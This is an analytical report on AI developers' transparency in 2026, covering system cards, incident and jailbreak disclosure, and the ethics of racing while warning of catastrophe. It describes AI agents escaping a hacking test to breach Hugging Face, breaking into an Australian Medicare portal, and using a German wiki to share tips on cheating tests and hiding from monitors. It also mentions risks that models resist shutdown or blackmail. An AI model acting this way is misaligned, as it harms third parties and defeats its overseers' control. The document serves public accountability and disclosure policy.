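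The same bias can affect how a developer interprets results. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without refusals could run covert influence campaigns, and the model scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test no longer distinguishes strong models from one another and because the campaigns targeted simulated people. Those objections are reasonable, but if a high score would not have changed the conclusion, a low score should not have reassured anyone either, and Anthropic could have said so before running the test.

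Developers also differ in how much they publish. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz, again writing as thezvi, called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" beside Anthropic's and doubted that its tests would have caught a new dangerous capability. This is one reader's judgement, made without a scoring method, and he did not think the model was likely to pose large new risks. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, but length is a poor measure of completeness, and few officials will have time to read a card that long.

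He proposes that every company run all the tests that any of them runs. This would make selective reporting harder and let readers compare models. But people interviewed by O'Brien and colleagues said that a test built for one company's model may not transfer easily to another's. A shared test also becomes useless once models get nearly full marks on it, so the companies would have to keep working together to replace it.

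Developers also need to correct their reports. Two days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic revised the model's *System Card* (2026) and listed the changes at the front. The list includes, for example, a correction to some charts that had carried the wrong model's name. A dated list like this takes almost no effort to produce, and it lets readers see whether a developer has changed a safety claim after the model went on sale.

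## Disclosing incidents and flaws

A system card describes what a model did in its developer's planned tests. In 2026 people also learned what AI models could do from unplanned break-ins. An incident is stronger evidence than a test score because the model has used the ability on a real target, but it also has a victim who needs to be warned. A flaw in a model's safeguards shows instead that users can get past the refusals and filters, even if no one has yet done so to cause harm. Outsiders find many of these flaws, and the developer can't fix them until someone there reads the report.

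### Break-ins by AI agents in 2026

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the test's solutions. Hugging Face stopped them and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its models were responsible. It asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI published preliminary findings the next day (OpenAI, 2026). Technical reports followed on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue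 AI attack on Hugging Face*).

| Incident | Began | Developer knew | Affected party knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from its own monitoring | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September, by email | Later in September |
| German wiki | May | Some weeks before 4 September | June, when moderators began deleting pages | 4 September |

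In the Medicare case, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent broke into a statistics portal run by the government agency Services Australia and retrieved some non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, the American date, to 10 September, the Australian date, so the true gap was about 83 days.

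Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delay from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not email the agency until 29 days later. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for tips from the public. Staff saw it about 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

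OpenAI's policy for software flaws is generally to use the recipient's own reporting channel. That is sensible when a researcher has only noticed a flaw, but here OpenAI's model had already exploited it, which put OpenAI in the position of both finder and intruder. Phoning Australia's cybersecurity agency would probably have saved several days.

The German case involved DseWiki, a little-used site for programmers that anyone could edit. OpenAI agents used it to exchange tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. Outside researchers found more than 15,000 edits in late August. According to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), people familiar with the matter said OpenAI officials had known for weeks. The company denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It later said it had not disclosed the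 activity because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. The site's moderators had been deleting the agents' pages since June, so the activity affected people outside OpenAI, even though the company's description may be fair from inside a research laboratory.

Other developers have also been slow to disclose incidents. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and disclosed another case in September, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* lists Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among companies that reported incidents months after they happened.

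### Which deadlines applied

Counsel Stack, a legal database, gives the text of SB 53's reporting rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* lists deadlines from the EU code of practice. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* describes the voluntary framework OpenAI adopted in September.

| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report | Did it apply? |
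|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, an appropriate authority such as the police | In force, but probably covered none of these incidents; Hugging Face is arguable |
| EU code of practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | EU AI Office and national authorities | Fits Hugging Face best; doubtful for Medicare and the wiki |
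| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | State officials | No; not yet in force |
| OpenAI's framework | 6 business days for simple cases, 12 for minor investigations, none for complex ones | The public | Began on 16 September |

SB 53 covers only a "critical safety incident". Most of the definition given by Counsel Stack requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and none of these break-ins is known to have injured anyone. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. FindLaw's version of this clause excludes tests designed to elicit such deception. The Hugging Face agents were being tested on hacking rather than deception, so that exclusion might not have helped OpenAI. Still, a prosecutor would have to connect the deception to a catastrophe as large as the law describes.

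Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, thinks current American transparency laws would not cover the incidents. Nolan (2026), who quotes him in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, also gives a two-day European reporting deadline for the most severe cases. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received OpenAI's report on the wiki, but not when the report had arrived, so it is unclear whether OpenAI met any European deadline in that case. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in a blog post within a day of its discovery, but that does not replace a report to the AI Office.

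The European code probably fits the Medicare case poorly, because the victim was outside the EU and the model was internal. If the five-day limit had applied, OpenAI's report would have been due by 17 August. But all the legal deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, and 54 of the 83 days had passed by the time OpenAI recorded this one, so a 15-day limit would have reduced the total only to 69 days.

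A deadline of this kind also gives a careless developer a reason not to look for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in during a review of billions of past runs, and a company that did no such review would have had nothing to report. Legislators would therefore need to require monitoring as well. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several earlier signs that models were escaping their test environments.

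Under these AI laws, reports also go to officials rather than to the victim. California exempts the reports from its public-records law and, from 2027, will publish only a yearly summary without names. A developer could therefore meet every deadline in the table without Services Australia learning of the incident.

OpenAI's framework sets no deadline for the cases most likely to have victims. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), the Hugging Face incident would have gone on the track for large investigations, which has no fixed timetable. OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice on such cases as soon as possible. It can reasonably delay publication while a victim repairs its systems, but the repairs don't justify a delay in telling the victim. A deadline could also speed up publication considerably. OpenAI discovered some of the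 incidents in the six reports released with the framework on 25 May, 114 days before it published them, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*.

A proposed US law, the FRONTIER Act, would broaden what counts as a critical safety incident. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that three of its four triggers require no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, deception of the developer, and loss of control. The last would probably have covered the Hugging Face incident. A narrower trigger might be easier to apply, such as a model entering or altering someone else's system without permission. This would cover the break-ins without requiring a report every time a model disobeys an instruction inside a laboratory.

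### What each group needed to know

The victim needs a warning on the day the developer has good reason to suspect an intrusion. The warning should include the times, the systems involved and a person to call, so that the victim can preserve its records and shut the intruder out. An explanation of why the model broke in can wait. Services Australia's portal stayed online for 88 days after the break-in, and anyone else who found the flaw in that time could have used it.

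Early notices will contain mistakes, but developers can correct them. In its first notice, Hugging Face reported access to limited internal data and credentials while it was still assessing the effects on customers, and it published a fuller account on 27 July. The blogger Dubach thinks the first notice expressed the right degree of certainty. OpenAI added dated updates to its July statement as it found other affected accounts, and said it would notify the services concerned.

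Other developers need to know within days what kind of test went wrong and which safeguard failed, so that they can check their own. They don't need the victim's name or the method of entry, though the makers of any faulty software involved do need to know the method. OpenAI privately told the maker of the affected software about the previously unknown flaw its agents had used.

Public disclosure can usually wait until the victim has fixed the vulnerability. After that, people need to know how serious the incident was, how long it went unnoticed, what the developer has changed, and roughly how common such incidents are. OpenAI warned that its six reports don't show how common they are. It could publish a count of incidents together with the number of runs it searched.

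The victim and the developer may both prefer silence. On 18 September, three days after the Medicare portal went offline, a Services Australia executive planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. A short embargo would have been reasonable while staff checked that the agent had done nothing else. But a government that has been hacked also has an interest in avoiding embarrassment, so such agreements should expire on a set date, as software embargoes do.

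Outside investigators can check a developer's account if they have enough access. OpenAI limited the outside review of the Hugging Face breach to roughly the week around it. Nolan reports that the review therefore excluded a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and that the investigators had only a few days on site. They could check part of the company's account, but couldn't establish whether there were other incidents like the breach.

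### Reporting a flaw in a model's safeguards

A *jailbreak* is a way to get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A *universal* jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers who find one often have nowhere safe to report it. Both work in AI safety research, and Gleave runs an organisation that tests models for developers.

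The hospital researcher could demonstrate the flaw on a test copy with no patients in it, but a tester can demonstrate a jailbreak only by making the model produce something it should refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. The report may then be dangerous itself, and testing for such output breaks the developer's usage rules.

Developers can't always fix a jailbreak by changing one line of code. Google has said that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, and it directs users to feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. This is a good reason to accept reports, although blocking one class does not protect a model from the next. Research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models.

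Many people who find flaws also have no obvious place to report them. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, if they have such programmes at all. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced detailed guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. A company's lawyers may even prefer that it ignore such reports, because a record that it knew of a risk could help someone sue it later.

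OpenAI and Anthropic pay researchers who find jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must first be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement, which can stop them from discussing a flaw even after the company has fixed it. The company then grades the flaw by criteria the researchers can't see, and it has a reason to understate the flaw's severity because a serious jailbreak undermines its claims about safety.

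Anthropic has shown that a more open arrangement is possible. After the US government suspended access to Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak, the company opened an unpaid programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can submit one without a confidentiality agreement, publish it once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. Anthropic also worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared severity scale for such jailbreaks. No comparable public programme covers jailbreaks for biological weapons, where publishing a working method could do more harm. Even there, a researcher could describe the flaw in general terms once the developer has fixed it and keep the prompts private.

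### Protecting researchers who test in good faith

A *safe harbour* is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow stated rules. Developers' existing promises may not cover jailbreaks, because many apply only to ordinary security flaws. One developer says in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that it permits good-faith testing "via our bug bounty program". That leaves researchers outside the programme unsure whether their testing is permitted.

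SB 53 does little for outside researchers who find flaws in AI models. Its whistleblower rules protect certain employees of developers. Members of the public may report a critical safety incident to the state, but a jailbreak that hasn't hurt anyone would not normally qualify as one.

Under a useful safe harbour, a developer would agree not to sue or ban testers who use their own accounts, stop once they have shown the flaw, keep harmful output private and report promptly. Attackers might pose as researchers, but anyone who kept extracting weapon instructions after proving the flaw would lose the protection. The developer's promise would not bind prosecutors or other companies, so fuller protection would need legislation.

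### When a flaw affects several developers

Jailbreaks sometimes work on models from several companies. If a researcher reports one to a single developer, the confidentiality agreement may not clearly allow her to warn the others. An attacker needs only one model that still has the flaw. If five developers each had an independent 80% chance of fixing it within a month, the chance that all five would do so would be about 33%.

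Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would verify reports, grade them on a common scale and tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would have a limited embargo period to fix the flaw. Afterwards the researcher could publish and receive a reward, and the clearinghouse would release figures on how long each company took. In July 2026 a group of American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to CERT/CC, which already coordinates reports of software flaws. The tool's value will depend on whether developers respond to the reports.

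A store of working jailbreaks would attract thieves, so the clearinghouse would need strong security and should delete methods it no longer needs. Open-weight models are harder, because an embargo would never end if it had to last until every downloaded copy was safe. The clearinghouse could instead set a fixed date to disclose the flaw's existence and name the developers that have fixed it, while withholding the method for as long as dangerous copies remain in use.

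## Whether warning of catastrophe contradicts building the technology

The companies behind the break-ins of 2026 kept training more capable models while warning the public about them. In January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that humanity would soon hold "almost unimaginable power" and might lack the maturity to wield it. In its stock-market prospectus later that year, Anthropic told investors that each version of its Claude model directly speeds up development of the next, according to Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d'Anthropic se défend de vouloir "céder le libre arbitre humain"* (2026). Many people think these two statements can't honestly come from the same company. Their charge goes roughly like this:

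1. The developer says that building advanced AI risks catastrophe.
2. It builds such AI and speeds up the field.
3. Someone who believed the warning would not build the technology.
4. So the developer is insincere, irrational or acting wrongly.

Premises 1 and 2 are easy to establish for Anthropic and OpenAI, so the argument depends on premise 3. The conclusion also combines three accusations that need different evidence. A critic who calls a developer insincere has to show that its leaders don't believe their own warnings, for instance because they said something else in private. If she calls it irrational, she has to show that its beliefs, aims and actions are inconsistent. The accusation that it is acting wrongly needs a moral premise, and can be true even if the developer is sincere and rational. For example, a factory owner who knowingly poisons a river with his waste because installing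 a filter would lose him customers is acting wrongly, but he isn't lying or confused.

### Why a developer can fear the race and stay in it

The skipper of a fishing boat can believe that the fleet is destroying the cod and still go out tomorrow. He would stay in port for a season if everyone did, but if he alone stays, the cod still disappear and he loses his income. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*. Each player most prefers that everyone hold back, but would rather carry on if the others do.

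The numbers below show how good each outcome is in the eyes of one AI developer. They are illustrative.

| | The others pause | The others continue |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 4 | 0 |
| It continues | 3 | 2 |

The developer thinks the race is dangerous, so it values a general pause at 4 and a general race at 2. Continuing while the others pause is worth 3. Pausing alone is worst, at 0, because the danger remains and the developer has lost its influence over it. If *q* is the probability that the others pause, pausing is worth 4*q* and continuing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or *q* + 2, so pausing is better only if *q* is above two-thirds. If each of four rivals would independently pause with a probability of 0.9, the chance that all four do is about 66%, just below that threshold. The developer would therefore continue even though everybody probably wants to stop.

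Premise 3 is false as it stands, because a developer can consistently say "This is dangerous for all of us" and "I will continue while others do." Amodei's stated position is close to the one in the table. He wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*), and he asked the whole industry to slow down together.

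A developer can be consistent and still act wrongly, though. The 0 for pausing alone assumes that less careful developers would then take the lead, which may be untrue. The numbers also reflect only the developer's preferences, while everyone else shares the danger without having chosen it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills humanity within a decade above 10%. With about eight billion people alive, each percentage point of that risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Whether a developer acts wrongly therefore depends heavily on whether its work raises or lowers the total risk, and perhaps also on whether anyone has the right to take such a gamble for other people.

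### What would be inconsistent

If the payoff for continuing alone were 5 instead of 3, the developer would do better by continuing no matter what the others did, and it would break any voluntary pause. It could still sincerely want a law that stopped everyone, since it gets 4 if everyone stops and 2 if everyone continues. But it would prefer a law that stopped only its rivals. A developer that says common limits are necessary and then works against them, or makes an exception for itself, is acting against its stated aim.

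A developer would also contradict itself if it named a stopping point and went past it. If it promises not to train a model beyond a certain capability without certain safeguards, competition is no excuse for doing so, because the developer knew about the competition when it made the promise. It can avoid the contradiction by withdrawing the stopping point before passing it, as Anthropic did in 2026, but then people have less reason to believe its next promise.

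A developer can also be inconsistent in a subtler way, by doing too little to make a general pause possible. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) is unsure whether it can be moral to build a dangerous technology because one would do it more safely than the competition, but is confident that anyone who does so must also do everything in their power to "change the circumstances". This follows from the game, since a developer that really ranks a general pause first should try to raise *q* by saying plainly that it would stop if the others did and by helping to build ways to check that everyone has stopped.

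The game also justifies keeping up with rivals more easily than it justifies pulling ahead of them. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed actions by Anthropic that looked like attempts to pull ahead, including about $500 billion in computing deals and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. He also cited a comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied, in a response reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that a company has far more influence over the industry's standards if it is at the frontier. That may be true, but it could excuse almost any amount of acceleration, so a developer that relies on this argument ought to be able to say what its lead has achieved.

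### The warning as a sales pitch

Some critics think the warnings are there to sell the product. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* makes this case best. Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion seventeen days after Amodei published his January essay. The article argues that calling a technology the most consequential in history both cautions the public and excites investors. When a company calls itself the responsible one, it makes a moral claim that also sets it apart from its competitors, and a warning about China makes investing in its next funding round seem patriotic. The article adds that Amodei's remedies, such as transparency laws and progressive taxation, were too modest for someone who thought civilisation might be a year or two from serious danger.

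In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that the warnings helped the industry against regulators. Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. AI executives, he says, instead drew attention to future catastrophes while European politicians were busy with discrimination, deepfakes and other harms that had already occurred. In September 2023 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the executives' warning about extinction and praised the industry's voluntary rules, and she later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

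Both articles show that the warnings were convenient, but not that the speakers disbelieved them. The New Republic itself calls the situation more "structurally tragic" than hypocritical. The AI Act also ended up with duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, so talk of future dangers did not spare the largest developers from regulation. Amodei has since asked for much stronger remedies than he did in January.

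Several other facts are hard to explain if the warnings are only marketing:

- **They are older than the companies.** Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI.
- **People with nothing to sell give them too.** Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, never joined a large technology company and has become one of the best-known people to warn of extinction.
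- **Most of the industry has said the opposite.** In 2023 Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of Nvidia both said that they weren't worried, while AI was making their companies much richer. If fear sold AI so well, one would expect them to have used it.
- **Some warnings are expensive.** Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone, has pledged to donate his equity, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter (Zvi, in *AI #195*).

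Hubinger backed Coxon in public while still working for Anthropic. The State of AI reports that he wrote "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. This was about three weeks before investors were expected to see a prospectus, which suggests the warning was not marketing. Warnings also create legal exposure. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. A developer's own statements are obvious evidence of what it knew.

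Altman's record is more awkward. In November 2023, when OpenAI was far richer, he said he didn't think humanity would go extinct. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* reports that in June 2026 he and OpenAI's chief scientist proposed an international body with the power to slow frontier development. He may have changed his mind twice or said what suited the company each time, and his public statements fit either explanation.

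### What Anthropic told investors

If the warnings were mainly meant to attract capital, one would expect them to appear at full strength in the documents companies write for investors. OpenAI and Anthropic both filed draft prospectuses confidentially in June 2026. Altman later signalled that OpenAI would not go ahead with its listing because of mounting safety risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October and listed on 19 November, selling shares at $83 to raise $81.3 billion. Trading opened at $111.50, which valued the company at about $2 trillion.

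Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, compared a leaked draft of Anthropic's filing with the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and went public in June. Risk factors took up about 80 of 261 pages (31%) in Anthropic's draft and about 38 of 277 (14%) in SpaceX's prospectus. Anthropic also acknowledged in the draft that models may notice when the company is testing them. The published version has 93 pages of risk factors out of 335. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that models might resist shutdown or resort to blackmail, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

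The page count makes the filing look more candid than it is. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing closely and finds that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. In his view, Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, and tried to sound like a normal company. The theory that warnings of catastrophe are a sales pitch predicts the opposite.

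The prospectus is not strong evidence of sincerity either. Investors can sue a company for hiding a risk but can rarely sue it for listing too many, so the company's lawyers have good reason to include everything. A statement that something "could" happen also gives no probability.

Investors may also care less about extinction than it seems they should. Mowshowitz points out that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds perform identically. So does every other asset, which means the possibility gives investors no reason to buy something else. A smaller disaster could give them one, because a lawsuit or a forced shutdown could ruin Anthropic while its competitors survive. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate issue was what "model misbehavior" means for the company's ability to grow.

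The filing does strengthen premise 2. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's core plan is to have its models help build their successors, and it told investors that it would otherwise lose to its rivals. He also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Yet on the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary", whatever the business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Investors and the public could form quite different ideas of what the company would do if its rivals refused to slow down.

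Eleven days later Amodei announced that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and had paused general releases of new frontier models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is significant on that scale, which counts against the view that Anthropic only talks about the danger.

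### What the companies lobbied for

Warnings might also help established companies write rules that keep newcomers out. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made this charge against Amodei's latest proposals. So far the charge doesn't fit the laws well, because California's heaviest duties fall only on the largest frontier developers, and limiting the pace of frontier development would mostly slow the companies already at the frontier. But a company that helps draft a law can shape its details, so the specific bills matter more than the company's general attitude toward regulation.

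| Bill | Main effect | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Binding safety duties for developers of large models | Opposed | Asked for changes, then neutral |
| California SB 53 (2025, in force) | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Opposed | Supported |
| Illinois SB 3444 (proposed 2026) | Protection from liability for catastrophes | Supported | Opposed |

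OpenAI's record is harder to reconcile with its warnings. A company can consistently want national or international rules and oppose a patchwork of state ones, which might explain OpenAI's position on the two Californian bills. It doesn't explain why OpenAI supports SB 3444, which is also a state bill. Under SB 3444, developers would not be liable for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for over $1 billion in property damage (Fortune, 2026). The protection would cover only developers that had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, according to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026). A developer that had published its reports but was careless would still not have to pay for the kind of disaster that OpenAI says it fears.

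The companies' allies have also fought each other in elections. In a congressional primary in Manhattan, groups that included one backed by Anthropic spent $19 million supporting Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future, a group tied to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent $8 million against him, though it told CNBC that it supports the RAISE Act. Fortune (2026) reports that Bores lost to a candidate neither side had backed. Brockman and his wife gave Leading the Future $25 million, about a third of what it had raised, according to The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group. OpenAI has tried to distance itself from Leading the Future.

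Anthropic's record looked much better until October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. In June, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. The draft would have let officials block a model only if they persuaded a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic (Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*). The judge would not have had to defer to the officials or to independent evaluators. The bill would also have overridden several state laws, including SB 53. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill might have made dangerous models harder to stop.

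Anthropic had an understandable motive, because the Trump administration had barred it from Pentagon contracts in February and forced it to switch off two models in June. A company can want strong limits and still distrust the people who would enforce them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI thought this might justify weaker emergency powers. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" overall, though weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act. Hashim and Mowshowitz also credit the draft with improvements, such as letting a court stop a company's internal use of a model.

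But distrust of the president is a better reason to require a judge than to take powers away from the states or to bar the Commerce Department from ever setting standards for evaluators. In June Anthropic had said that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports. This is the clearest case of Anthropic working against limits it says are needed.

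Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, defended the draft as a translation of older proposals and promised to revise its treatment of state law (Zvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). On 30 November Amodei went further and asked Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model could help build the next one, a rule that would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals. The company has therefore supported real limits on itself, but it needed public criticism to drop some of the exceptions.

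### Weighing an interested witness

Hypocrisy may be a reason to distrust a speaker's promises, but it doesn't change the evidence for the warning. A doctor who smokes is still right that smoking causes cancer, and the break-ins of 2026 would still have happened even if every AI executive were a cynic.

A listener who can't judge the evidence herself has to decide how much weight to give a warning. That depends on how much more likely the speaker is to give the warning if it is true than if it is false. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious. A company that profits from sounding important might have a 90% chance of warning her if the danger were serious and a 60% chance if it weren't. Its warning would multiply the odds by 1.5, raising her estimate to only about 14%. An independent scientist might have a 60% chance of warning her if the danger were serious and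 a 15% chance if it weren't. That warning would multiply the odds by four, raising her estimate to about 31%.

A reader should give little weight to a company's warning about the technology it is building, but has no reason to count the warning as evidence of safety. It could lower her estimate of the danger only if companies were more likely to warn when the danger was absent than when it was real. She should also avoid counting a hundred warnings as a hundred independent pieces of evidence when the people giving them have mostly read the same papers.

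Statements that hurt the speaker deserve more weight. Anthropic gains very little by admitting that its models may recognise its tests, so that admission is more informative than a general remark about existential risk. A developer's reassurances deserve the least weight, because it would like to call its model safe whether or not it is. People who distrust the warnings as self-serving sometimes accept the reassurances, although a company with a product to sell has a much more direct interest in reassuring people than in warning them.

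## The argument that a worse developer would build it anyway

A developer can fear the race and stay in it without contradicting itself, but whether it acts rightly depends partly on what would happen if it left. Developers often answer that someone less careful would take their place. This is the *replaceability argument*, the claim that abstaining achieves little because someone else would do the same thing, perhaps worse. For AI it needs three premises:

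1. Somebody will build advanced AI whether or not this developer does.
2. A careful developer at the frontier makes the outcome safer.
3. The danger it adds by speeding up the field is smaller than the danger it removes.

A developer that speeds up the field without making it safer does harm even if the technology is inevitable. People who use the argument casually tend to stop after its first premise, that the technology is inevitable.

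There is fairly good evidence that if any single developer declined to build a system, somebody else would build it. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, two computer scientists rebuilt it within months, and in 2026 open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. However, these followers had a leader to copy, so the fact that they caught up quickly doesn't show that they would have got there as soon by themselves.

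### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive gives a full version of the argument (Amodei, 2026). He thinks the odds of disaster depend on how people build AI, rather than being fixed like the odds in a dice roll, and that Anthropic can improve them for the whole industry through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes. Its responsible practices attract good researchers, which pushes rivals to match those practices, and its detailed risk reports help the public to oversee the industry. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

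The argument that Anthropic can push other developers to be safer is better than the claim that the good company must build powerful AI first, because Anthropic can reduce the risk even if a rival builds it first. Amodei says explicitly that he doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits to "a real tension", because while a leading company has more influence on other developers, "being ahead also accelerates the field".

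There is some evidence that practices spread this way. After Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators (outside assessors with close to an employee's access), OpenAI made the same promise. The recruits' stories are weaker evidence because, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out, people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it values. Rivals may therefore get an exaggerated idea of what recruits care about, though this does little harm if the practice is a good one.

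### An illustrative sum

Suppose that if a developer abstains, a rival leads and the risk of catastrophe is 20%. If the developer builds, it has a 0.3 chance of leading, and the risk is then 10%. Otherwise a rival leads, and the risk is 20% as before. The extra competitor also tightens the race, which adds *a* percentage points whoever leads. The total risk in percent is

0.3 × (10 + *a*) + 0.7 × (20 + *a*) = 17 + *a*

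Building therefore helps only if *a* is below 3 points. The table shows how this margin changes with the other numbers, which are all invented.

| Case | Chance of leading | Risk if it leads | Risk if a rival leads | Total before adding *a* | Largest *a* it can afford |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 17% | 3 points |
| The developer is less careful than it thinks | 0.3 | 15% | 20% | 18.5% | 1.5 points |
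| Rivals copy some of its safeguards | 0.3 | 10% | 18% | 15.6% | 4.4 points |
| It stays behind the leaders, and rivals copy less | 0.1 | 10% | 19% | 18.1% | 1.9 points |

If Amodei is right about the race to the top, most of the benefit may come from making rivals safer. A company that stays behind the leaders has a smaller margin, but it probably also adds less speed. For instance, if leading adds 4 points and following adds half a point, the total is 19.6% for the leader and 18.6% for the follower, which makes following the best option, though leading is still better than abstaining.

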